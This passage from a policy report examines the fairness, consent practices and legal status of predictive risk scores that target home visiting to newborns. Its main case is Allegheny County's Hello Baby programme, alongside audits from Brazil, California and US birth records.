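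The false alarm rate is also a poor guide to fairness because, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, it depends on how risk is spread within a group. Adding 1,000 very safe births to group A would cut its rate from 9.6% to 8.7% without changing anything for the families already in it. Equal recall and equal precision are better aims for a home visiting programme. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that a score can achieve both when base rates differ, if the agency accepts unequal false alarm rates.

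### Brazil's preventable neonatal deaths

The largest audit of a score for infant deaths, *Reducing inequalities using an unbiased machine learning approach to identify births*, linked Brazil's birth and death records for 2015 to 2017 using the unique number on each birth record. The data cover 8.8 million births and 59,615 neonatal deaths. The researchers classed 42,290 of the deaths as preventable and tried to predict only those.

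They fitted six kinds of model to 80% of the births and tested them on the other 20%. Boosted trees did best. The 5% of births with the highest scores included 85.4% of the preventable deaths, and 8.2% of the infants in that group died of preventable causes. When the team fitted the model to the earliest 80% of births and tested it on the latest 20%, the top 5% included 86.3% of the preventable deaths, so the result does not depend on mixing births from different years. Birth weight, the number of antenatal visits, gestation, earlier births and the Apgar score had the most influence on the predictions.

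The audit then compared four groups of mothers at the 5% cut-off.

| Mothers | Share of all births | Share of flagged births | Share of preventable deaths | Share of deaths the score found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 63.9% | 70.6% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| Little education | 20.2% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Under age | 5.0% | 7.6% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| Single | 44.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% | 49.3% |

Each of these groups had more than its share of deaths, so a score that finds deaths equally well in every group has to flag a disproportionate share of their births. The researchers conclude that this over-representation makes the score fair. If an agency instead flagged 5% of white births and 5% of non-white births, it would replace about 5,900 of the non-white births on the list with white births at lower predicted risk.

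Calculated from the published shares, recall was 85.0% for non-white births and 86.3% for white births, and precision was 8.1% and 8.4%. The false alarm rate was 5.1% for non-white births and 3.8% for white births. With recall and precision this similar, the difference in base rates leads to different false alarm rates.

The team reports no statistically significant bias against any of the four groups, but its test was too weak to support that conclusion for mothers with little education. It compared their share of the 7,221 deaths that the score found with their share of all 8,458 preventable deaths. Because the score found most of the preventable deaths, the two shares could hardly differ. The score worked slightly less well for these mothers. It found 83% of preventable deaths among their births and 86% among the rest, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in a thousand.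 Precision was also lower for them (7.3% against 8.5%).

The researchers could match only 79% of death records to a birth record and left out the rest. An infant whose death they could not match would usually stay in the data as a survivor. If deaths in poor or remote places more often go unmatched, the model underestimates the risk there, and no audit based on the same records can detect the error.

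The definition of a preventable death also suits hospitals better than home visitors. It excludes deaths from external causes, such as accidents, and deaths with no clear cause. Home visitors could probably do more about these deaths than about most of the deaths the model was built to predict.

### Accuracy by race in US birth certificates

Saravanou and colleagues fitted separate models to the birth certificates of white, Black and American Indian infants and tested each on later births from the same group. With ten survivors per death in the training data, the AUC was 0.84 for white infants, 0.83 for Black infants and 0.75 for American Indian infants. The gap for American Indian infants was similar or larger with other ratios of survivors to deaths. The model for American Indian infants was probably trained on far fewer deaths.

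They conclude that training a separate model for each race improves the predictions, but their results do not show this. They would have needed to score each group with the pooled model, fitted to all births, and compare the results with those of the separate models. The pooled model's overall AUC of 0.85 is not a substitute for that comparison, because it also reflects how well the model ranks infants of different races against each other. A pooled model might well do better for a small group, since it can learn from deaths in other groups how low birth weight and low Apgar scores relate to the risk of death.

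Similar AUCs for white and Black infants do not show that a model has equal error rates for both groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* examines criminal justice data in which the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, but the false alarm rate was much higher for Black defendants. An agency should calculate recall and precision for each group at the cut-off it plans to use.

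### The gap in Allegheny County

The racial gap in infant mortality is especially wide in the county that runs Hello Baby. *Allegheny County Infant Mortality Report 2015-2019* (Stewart, Monaghan and Brink, 2023) linked 372 infant deaths to birth certificates and found rates of 14.1 per 1,000 births for Black infants and 3.7 for white infants, a ratio of 3.8. Schultz and colleagues found a ratio of 3.25 for 2003 to 2013. The table gives some of the rates by insurance, birth weight and age at death.

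| Deaths per 1,000 births | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All infants | 3.7 | 14.1 | 3.8 |
| Mother had private insurance | 2.5 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Mother had Medicaid | 8.5 | 14.6 | 1.7 |
| Birth weight under 1,000 grams | 313 | 351 | 1.1 |
| Birth weight over 2,500 grams | 1.9 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Deaths after the first 28 days | 1.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

White infants on Medicaid died at 3.4 times the rate of privately insured white infants, while for Black infants the ratio was only 1.3. Medicaid status therefore identifies risk much better among white families than among Black ones. Infants of privately insured Black mothers had a higher death rate than infants of white mothers on Medicaid, so a rule that offers visits only to Medicaid families would leave out many Black infants at high risk.

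The racial gap in mortality was narrow among the smallest babies and wide among those of normal weight. A score that relies on birth weight can identify very small Black and white babies about equally well, but it captures little of the added risk to Black infants who look healthy at birth. Home visitors are more likely to be able to help these infants than the smallest ones.

The gap is similar for sleep-related deaths. Allegheny County's *Safe Sleep Saves Lives* (2026) reports that Black infants die suddenly and unexpectedly at two to three times the rate of white infants, and that these deaths rose in the county from 9 in 2020 to 23 in 2024. All 23 families in 2024 had already received safe sleep advice from a medical professional. Sending a visitor to the right family may therefore not be enough if the visitor only repeats that advice.

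### Race and income in California

Insurance is a crude measure of income, and birth certificates do not record income. *Maternal and Infant Health Inequality* (Kennedy-Moulton, Miller and colleagues, 2022) instead measures income by linking Californian births to parents' federal tax records. It covers only first-time mothers, and its analysis of infant deaths includes about 1.06 million births from 2007 to 2011.

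Infant mortality fell steadily as income rose, from 7.1 per 1,000 births in the poorest twentieth of families to 3.4 in the richest. Higher income did not close the gap between races. The rate was 6.4 for Black infants in the richest tenth of families and 5.8 for white infants in the poorest tenth. Kennedy-Moulton and colleagues say infant health is markedly worse in the richest Black families than in the poorest white families. The data strongly support this for low birth weight, which affected 14.0% of Black infants in the richest twentieth and 7.4% of white infants in the poorest. The difference in death rates is not statistically significant (P = .76), so it is safer to conclude that they are about equal.

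A poverty rule would offer a visitor to the white family in this comparison but not to the Black family, although their infants are at about the same risk. Kennedy-Moulton and colleagues conclude that policies aimed only at economic disadvantage cannot achieve racial equity in health. Income still helps identify high-risk families, because risk in the poorest families was twice that in the richest. But an agency that wants to reach high-risk Black infants also needs to use information besides income.

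The Californian data also show that simple scores based on the baby's condition can misjudge how risk varies with income. The richest parents had more babies with low birth weight than the poorest (10.2% against 8.2%) and more preterm babies (11.4% against 9.9%), mainly because the mothers were older and more often had twins. When Kennedy-Moulton and colleagues predicted deaths from birth weight and gestation alone, the richest families had the highest predicted mortality but the lowest actual mortality.

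A score of that kind is badly calibrated by income, and it would send visitors first to the families whose babies are most likely to survive. Birth weight alone identified two thirds of the deaths in the national birth certificate study, so it is a tempting basis for a simple rule. Adding family income, or a rough substitute such as Medicaid status, would probably correct much of the error by income.

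### Whether to use race as a predictor

The main argument for including race is calibration. A model that knew only birth weight would give every Allegheny County baby over 2,500 grams the average risk for that group, 2.4 deaths per 1,000. The actual rate for Black babies over that weight was 5.9, so the model would understate their risk by more than half, and some Black babies would lose places to white babies at lower risk. Adding other facts, such as the mother's age and education, would reduce this error but is unlikely to eliminate it, because the racial gap in mortality persists among mothers with similar insurance, education and income. Since the score leads to an offer of help, including race would direct more help to Black families.

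Vaithianathan and colleagues left race out of the Hello Baby model partly because community members they met were concerned that including it would introduce bias directly. Race had also added no power to predict foster care placement, though it might still help predict infant deaths. The Brazilian model included the mother's race, and race was the 18th most useful predictor in the US birth certificate model.

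Another argument against including race is that it stands in for causes of death the records leave out, such as the quality of a mother's care, the stress of discrimination or the air where she lives. Race does not itself cause deaths the way premature birth does, and an agency that relies on it may stop looking for the underlying causes. Families may also resent an offer that depends on their race, and fewer may accept it.

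Kleinberg and colleagues note, however, that a rule can be biased between groups even if it leaves out group membership, such as race, because other facts differ between the groups. For example, records of jail bookings and child welfare cases carry a good deal of information about race in a county where police and social workers treat families differently by race.

Whether to include race should depend mostly on the outcome the model predicts. If the model predicts a decision by officials, including race lets it learn any prejudice in those decisions directly. If it predicts deaths, which officials cannot easily invent, that danger is much smaller and the case for including race is stronger. In both cases the agency needs race in its audit data to check whether leaving race out of the score has caused the underestimate described above. In Michigan, McKane and colleagues used race to plan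 outreach in each county but not to decide which families could enrol.

### Removal as a biased proxy

Calibration and error rates can mislead if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the harm. Hello Baby's model predicts removal from home, which *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* describes as a proxy for abuse and neglect that usually go unobserved. Courts provide a check on the agency's removal decisions, but they see only the cases the agency brings.

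An ordinary audit can miss the problem. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 children, and 200 children in each suffer serious harm. Neighbours and hospitals report group A more often, so the agency removes 100 children from group A and 50 from group B. A model trained to predict these removals gives group A an average risk of 1% and group B 0.5%, although the children are in equal danger. An auditor who compares the predictions with actual removals finds the model perfectly calibrated.

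The predictors can be biased in a similar way, because public databases contain more information about families who use public services. Of the 459 candidate predictors for the Hello Baby model, 86 came from birth records and 373 came from child welfare, courts, jails, juvenile probation, homelessness services and public housing. These files show when a parent goes to a shelter after losing a home, but not when a parent stays with relatives instead. A family that has just moved to the county may also have few records there.

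The developers tried to limit this by using only what they call universal data systems, which are not explicitly restricted by income, and so left out health records. But they did not apply the rule strictly, since 40 of the candidate predictors concerned assisted housing, which is for people on low incomes. Even a system that serves everyone in principle, such as a court or jail, may see far more people from some neighbourhoods than others, depending on where the police patrol.

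Using the score could make the bias worse over time. Because visitors must report abuse, families the score selects may come to child protection's attention more often. If the county later refits the model to removals from those years, the model would learn partly from the effects of its own earlier scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues reply that research has found little or no effect from this kind of surveillance, and that the county trained the Priority provider's staff not to make unnecessary reports. The evaluators found that investigations fell after Hello Baby began, which is consistent with that reply. Even so, refitting only to births before the launch would be safer.

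The developers' main answer to the proxy problem is that high-scoring children were also 5.5 times as likely to die or nearly die from violence, accidents or maltreatment, harms that do not depend on an agency's decision to remove a child. This is good evidence that, across the county as a whole, the score measures real danger and not only whom the county watches.

This is weaker evidence that the score treats each group fairly, because a score can rank families well overall and still overstate the risk for one race or for families who use public services. Near-deaths count in the measure only if state law required a review, so they depend partly on official judgement. Some of the developers' other tests, such as whether the mother later became homeless or went to jail, use the same county systems that supply the predictors, so a family the county already watches closely would look worse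 on both the predictors and the tests.

A direct test would compare the rates of death and near-death among Black and white children with the same scores, which would be about equal if the score were fair. But the published rates imply only about 21 such events in the top 5% of scores over four years of births. Even if these were split evenly between two groups of equal size, one group's true rate could still be more than twice the other's. Narrowing that range to a factor of 1.5 either way would take about 90 events, or roughly 18 years of births in Allegheny County. To get an answer sooner, a county would have to pool its records with those of other places that use the same model.

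## Ethical reviews, parents' views and the law

Allegheny County asked two outside researchers to review the ethics of Hello Baby in 2019, more than a year before it began scoring newborns. *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling* (Veale, 2019) examined the risk model and made 20 recommendations. Veale studies technology policy at University College London. *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (Daro, 2019) examined the service and how parents would consent to it. Daro is a specialist in preventing child abuse at Chapin Hall, which later won part of the contract to evaluate the programme, so she was not fully independent, though her review is critical in places. The county replied to both in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020).

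### Notice and consent

Hello Baby scores every family that does not object. Daro calls this passive consent and accepts it only if the risk to families is minimal and written approval is impractical. If no institutional review board (a committee that vets research on people) had approved the arrangement, she wanted the county to explain why it did not ask parents to opt in. The county replied that it had no such board and that scoring "commits clients to nothing", because families can decline any service, but it did not explain why asking parents to opt in would be impractical.

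Daro writes that the model adds no risk or surveillance, but elsewhere she warns that visitors who know a family is high-risk may report it more readily, and that training is unlikely to remove this danger completely. If the warning is right, the risk may be small, but the county can't assume that it is minimal.

NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes most child removals, argues in *Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022) that leaving families out until they tick a box is just as practical as including them by default. That is true of the paperwork, since hospital staff already talk to new parents about the programme. But an opt-in system would lose parents who would not tick a box in a maternity ward but would later accept a visitor. Parents who would refuse both would not enrol under either system, and about two thirds of Priority families do not enrol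 even now, so the loss could be much smaller than the fall in the number of families scored. The county could measure it by asking for consent at some hospitals and comparing enrolment with the rest.

Few parents seem to opt out. In the county's 2021 figures, 313 of about 12,060 births were in none of the three tiers. If the families who opted out are among them, they made up at most 2.6% of births. A rate that low could mean that parents do not mind being scored, or that they did not notice they had a choice. Daro expected outreach workers to miss as many as 20% of parents in hospital. She suggested asking hospitals for totals showing whether teenagers, first-time parents or women with little prenatal care opted out more often. The county answered that its evaluation would compare families who took part with those who did not, but families can refuse the services without opting out of the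 score.

### What parents learn about their score

Veale recommended that families get a plain explanation on request and be able to see the data behind their score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote a script for outreach staff, *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model*. If a parent asks why she was selected, staff reply that the county supplies names of new parents "who might be interested in Hello Baby". They mention a predictive model only if she then asks how she got on the list. They say it shows how likely a family is to be involved with the child welfare system in the future, but it predicts how likely a court is to remove the child. Parents can look up their own service records on a county website, but not their score.

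The county's reason is that families prefer an approach based on their strengths to one based on risk. That is probably right for a first phone call, but it is less convincing for the notice parents use to decide whether to opt out. Daro worried that telling parents the county would review their records could "raise red flags". If accurate wording would lead more parents to opt out, the fact that parents don't opt out after reading vaguer wording is weak evidence that they agree.

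The county also oversells the model to parents. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* presents an AUC of 92% as accuracy and compares the model favourably with digital mammography. It correctly gives the precision as 20%, but then describes this as around one in four. Parents most need to know that about four in five families with the highest scores will not have a child removed.

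**Stigma.** Veale pointed out that if only high-scoring families can get a service, using it reveals their score, and some may refuse help to avoid the stigma. He recommended also admitting families on professional judgement. The county agreed, and hospitals and community agencies can now refer families too. This only partly hides a family's score. Suppose the model picked 60 of 100 Priority families and staff referred the other 40. Anyone who knew that a family was in the tier could infer at least a 60% chance of a top score, compared with 10% for births in general. The protection has probably weakened since the county began scoring hospital referrals as well.

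Veale also recommended deleting scores once they had served their purpose, although he thought this gave limited protection because anyone with the model and the family's records could recalculate them. The county gives parents misleading information about this. It tells them that it will not keep the information the model generates, either electronically or on paper, but it told the reviewers that it will permanently maintain the databases in which it calculates scores, for research and validation.

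### Refusal, reports and investigations

The county promises never to report a family just for declining services. It also admits that accepting them may raise the chance of a report, because the law requires visitors to report maltreatment they observe. About 40% of the families eligible for the Priority tier already have an open child welfare case when the baby is born, and they may find it hard to refuse an offer from the department handling their case.

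Daro suggested enrolling these families automatically, without offering them the opt-out. The county was more protective and gave them the same right to opt out as anyone else. It also said that refusing would not affect their case, but this assurance was weaker because the county called it its "current thinking". Daro also wanted staff to tell parents that some problems could lead to a report if left alone, and that the services were a way to avoid one. That is honest, but a parent could easily hear it as a threat.

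Veale's main concern was function creep, in which an agency builds a system for one purpose and later uses it for another. He asked the county for a pledge with public core terms. It should be as binding as possible, outsiders should be able to challenge breaches, and the county should have to announce any changes publicly. The county pledged to use the model only for voluntary services "as described here and updated over time". This pledge is public, but the county can rewrite it and gives outsiders no way to enforce it. The county also promised to follow the findings of a University of Pittsburgh task force on public algorithms, though the task force cannot legally bind the county. Its members, as listed by Pitt Cyber, included a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania.

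NCCPR predicts that the county will break its promise after a child dies and someone leaks that the father had a high score. This is speculation, but a voluntary promise is weakest under that kind of pressure. But the county has less reason to break it than NCCPR suggests, because it already scores families reported to its child abuse hotline.

Most of the promises rest on policy, which a future director could change.

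| Promise or duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Parents can opt out of scoring | County policy |
| Parents can refuse services | Mainly law, since an agency generally needs a court order to compel a family |
| Refusing does not lead to a report | County policy; the law asks for reports of suspected abuse, but it also protects people who report in good faith |
| Scores stay out of investigations | County policy |
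| The county does not keep scores | County policy, with conflicting statements |
| Visitors report suspected abuse | State law |

### The case against allocating by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object more broadly to predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about them based on the prediction. They identified 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight closely. They found evidence, some of it circumstantial, that all eight had the same seven flaws. They conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default until its developers show how it avoids these flaws.

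Hello Baby fits the definition, though it was not one of the eight. The table checks it for each of the seven flaws, using the evidence on how it has worked.

| Flaw | Does it apply to Hello Baby? |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Yes, so far: foster care placements have not clearly fallen |
| The model predicts a stand-in for the real concern | Yes: it predicts removal, not harm |
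| The training data differ from the place or time of use | Possibly: it learned from births in 2012–2015 |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Partly: about 80% of top-scoring children are never removed before age three |
| Performance differs between groups | Unknown for deaths, which are too few to compare |
| People cannot contest the decision | Partly: a family can refuse or request help, but cannot see or correct its score |
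| People change their behaviour in response | Possibly: parents may avoid services that create records |

The flaw that matters most for infant deaths is the gap between prediction and decision. Home visiting needs more than a prediction, because nobody has established how many deaths the visits prevent or for which families. Some economists argue that a prediction is enough for many policy problems, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires a forecast of rain but no study of whether umbrellas work. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem like this.

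If the burden of proof lies with the agency, it needs a trial, but a trial raises the ethical problem of withholding extra help from some high-scoring families. The county originally planned to offer intensive services to 240 such families a year and leave another 110 with the usual services. Veale noted that a similar objection had helped to end the New Zealand project. He suggested comparing families at hospitals outside the pilot, or letting families in the control group ask for a separate assessment. The county did neither and served everyone who qualified, so its evaluators could not separate the programme's effect from the pandemic's. Because the Priority service began in about a quarter of the county, the county could have chosen the next neighbourhoods by lottery without withholding any available places.

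### The hotline tool

One of the eight systems in Wang and colleagues' study is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the same county has used since 2016. When someone reports a child to the abuse hotline, the tool gives the staff member handling the call a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will be removed from home if the county investigates. Only a supervisor can decide against investigating a report in the top 15% of risk. Veale found that supervisors did so fairly often, which he took as a sign of independent judgement.

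Critics object that the tool predicts foster care placement or repeated reports instead of maltreatment, and that false alarms send investigators to innocent families. NCCPR says that algorithms predicting terrible harm are wrong more than 95% of the time. It does not show how it calculated that figure, but a high share of false alarms is normal when predicting rare outcomes. Oregon withdrew a similar tool after news reports of racial bias in Allegheny County's tool.

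Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019) defends the tool and quotes the county's reviewers, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, as finding "significant ethical issues" in not using the most accurate measure of risk available. But according to NCCPR (2019), Dare and Gambrill approved the tool partly on the premise that the county would not apply it to every newborn. California's social services department has called scoring all births unethical because it targets families who have had no contact with child welfare. Since Hello Baby scores all births, the county has to argue that an offer of help is different from an investigation.

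### Why an offer is different from a sanction

A child welfare investigation is imposed on a family and can end with the child being removed. A false positive in Hello Baby usually means some unwanted phone calls. The moral difference is large, but it depends on families being able to refuse safely and on the offer not leading to an investigation.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the second condition matters. Of 1,000 families in the original Priority tier, about 800 would not have had a child removed. If the score triggered investigations, all 800 would be investigated. With voluntary visits, about 324 of the 1,000 enrol. Suppose that visitors make two unnecessary reports per 100 enrolled families, leading to about six investigations. The enrolled families would otherwise have about two infant deaths after the first month, and visits that prevented a fifth of them would prevent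 0.4 deaths. That is about 16 unnecessary investigations for each death prevented. Many people would accept that trade, but they would need to know about it. The real number of extra reports may be close to zero, since investigations fell after the programme began.

When a score is used to distribute help, missing someone who needs it is usually the more serious error. Wang and colleagues' study includes ImpactPro, which selected patients for extra medical support by predicting their healthcare costs. People with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest, so the software underestimated those needs. A false negative in Hello Baby is similarly hard to see, because the family never gets a call. Keeping other routes to help open therefore matters more than perfecting the opt-out.

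Veale and Daro also see some value in a score, unlike some critics. Daro accepts that the county has to ration places in its most intensive services somehow, and that the model at least applies the same rule to everyone.

### The case that existing rules do worse

Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, argue that critics should compare an algorithm with the rule it would replace, which is usually one based on categories. Officials start with a vague goal, pick attributes that seem relevant, such as income or age, set thresholds for them and combine them into a rule. Few agencies test whether the rule achieves the goal, and interest groups can get a favoured category added. The federal home visiting programme's priority list fits this description, since it includes current and former members of the armed forces regardless of the risk to their babies.

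Wang and colleagues call this analysis insightful but reply that agencies could test their existing rules, and that a formula simple enough to work out by hand can predict about as well as machine learning. The Illinois results support both sides. The old form was clearly worse than a model, but a better paper form made up more than half of the difference. Moon and Guha (2026) focus instead on how a system's ranks and weights decide who comes first, an issue that also arises with paper forms.

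Many home visiting programmes already score families. Daro reports that Healthy Families America requires at least 40 points on the Family Stress Checklist questionnaire, and that a Los Angeles programme requires 50 on a different one. Little research supports these cut-offs, and some change with the number of places available. Parents also have to tell a stranger about abuse, addiction or violence, and those with more to hide may be less open. Linking county records avoids that problem, but it removes the choice parents have on a questionnaire about what to reveal.

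Daro noted that few of the model's variables describe a mother's current health, support or access to care. First-time parents, who account for about 40% of births, have also had less time to build up the records that produce a high score. Yet the trials with the most hopeful results on deaths enrolled only first-time mothers. A programme that filled all its places by this score could turn away the families for whom the evidence is best.

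### What parents and workers think

The most relevant study of families' views, which the county itself cites, is by Anna Brown and colleagues (2019). They held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency staff and service providers. Distrust of the existing system was a major reason for discomfort with algorithms, and better communication and more openness helped. One participant, whom the county quotes, thought the computer should be the reason for approaching a family but should not determine how it is done. Workshops like these can't measure how common each concern is.

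The county also met groups of parents, with a focus on fathers, as well as frontline staff, paediatricians, judges and civil rights organisations. It tells parents that it incorporated all their input, but does not say how many people took part or what they disagreed about. Lery and Benatar interviewed 81 people involved in the programme and held focus groups with 40 parents between 2020 and 2024. They presented results on how well the programme reached families, but not on how parents felt about being scored.

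Organisations that work with families were uneasy about sharing data. Lysy reports that some gave the county only records without names, while others asked families to sign consent forms. One partner said it did not want families to see it as part of the county or child welfare. Some clinic staff in Baltimore were also wary of the city's prenatal form because they were concerned for undocumented patients.

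Parents' attitudes to algorithms in other settings may not carry over to family services. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, studied parents' views of algorithms that allocate school resources. Parents have much less to fear from a list for extra school support than from one drawn up by the department that investigates child abuse.

None of this shows whether fear of surveillance keeps families away from care. It plausibly does, especially for parents who have already lost a child to foster care. The fear would probably keep families away from shelters and addiction treatment more than from giving birth in hospital, since few women would avoid hospital because of a postcard that comes afterwards. Of the Priority families that staff reached, 59% did not enrol, but this doesn't show how many were afraid, since they may have been busy or already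 getting help. A better test would compare attendance at prenatal and infant check-ups before and after the launch, in Allegheny County and in similar counties without a score, and look separately at families with a child welfare history.

### The law in Europe

European law would make several of Allegheny County's policies mandatory. The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. A score used to decide which families get a nurse probably counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that play only a minor part in a decision, but not those that profile individuals, as a risk score does.

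Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A public body that uses one must assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell people that it is using it. People whom a decision significantly harms can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Act as passed in 2024 applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this group of systems, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. This needs the agreement of the European Parliament and member governments, so an agency should check the text in force before relying on either date.

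The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. It covers scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits when the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated setting. Offering a family a nurse is hard to describe as harm, but an agency that passed the same score to investigators would come closer to breaking the ban.

The Act does not cover a paper form that staff score by hand, even if the form is less accurate and less fair than a model. Lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers a plain logistic regression like Hello Baby's, because the Commission's 2025 guidance excludes some simple statistical methods from the definition of AI.

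The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whatever the method. Veale drew on two of its principles: purpose limitation, which restricts reusing data for a new, incompatible purpose, and data minimisation, which means using no more data than the purpose requires. The law also generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the person explicitly consents, a contract requires the decision or a law with safeguards authorises it. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if others rely on it heavily. An agency that used scores to choose which families to visit, with no one reviewing the list, would therefore need a specific legal basis. Parents would also have a right to object to the processing, and the agency could override their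 objection only for compelling reasons.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the country's version of the rule. It allows more automated decisions, with safeguards such as human review, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Any useful score for predicting infant deaths would need such data. An earlier British review of machine learning in children's social care recommended national rules for designing and using it responsibly, according to Oxford University Department of Education's *New report on ethics of machine learning techniques in children's social care*. The review also warned that poor data could hide real risks or subject families to interventions they did not need.

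### The law in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR for state and county agencies. The rules depend on the kind of record:

- State law governs birth and death certificates, including which agencies can use them and for what.
- Federal law limits the use of Medicaid records to purposes directly connected with running the programme, which include providing services to the people it covers.
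- States that take federal child protection grants must keep abuse and neglect records confidential, with exceptions for agencies that need them to protect children.
- The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, doctors and insurers. It lets them give information to public health authorities without the patient's consent for purposes such as preventing disease or injury.
- Federal rules on addiction treatment records are stricter and usually require the patient's consent.

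AISP's slides *Ethical considerations in predictive analytics* (2019) list holdings that include birth and autopsy records and data from mental health and addiction services, Medicaid and a commercial health plan. An agency that holds all these records may still not be free to combine them for outreach. The county left health claims out of the Hello Baby model for fairness, which also avoids some of the hardest legal questions. Washington's mortality model used Medicaid claims. A state could probably justify using a model like that to offer Medicaid families a service that Medicaid pays for, but would find it harder to justify passing the results to another department.

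Daro's test for passive consent resembles the federal rule for research on people, which lets a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. That rule covers research, not the routine delivery of services, so the county did not break it by scoring families without a board's approval. As a result, no outside body with the power to stop the scoring had to decide whether the risk was minimal.
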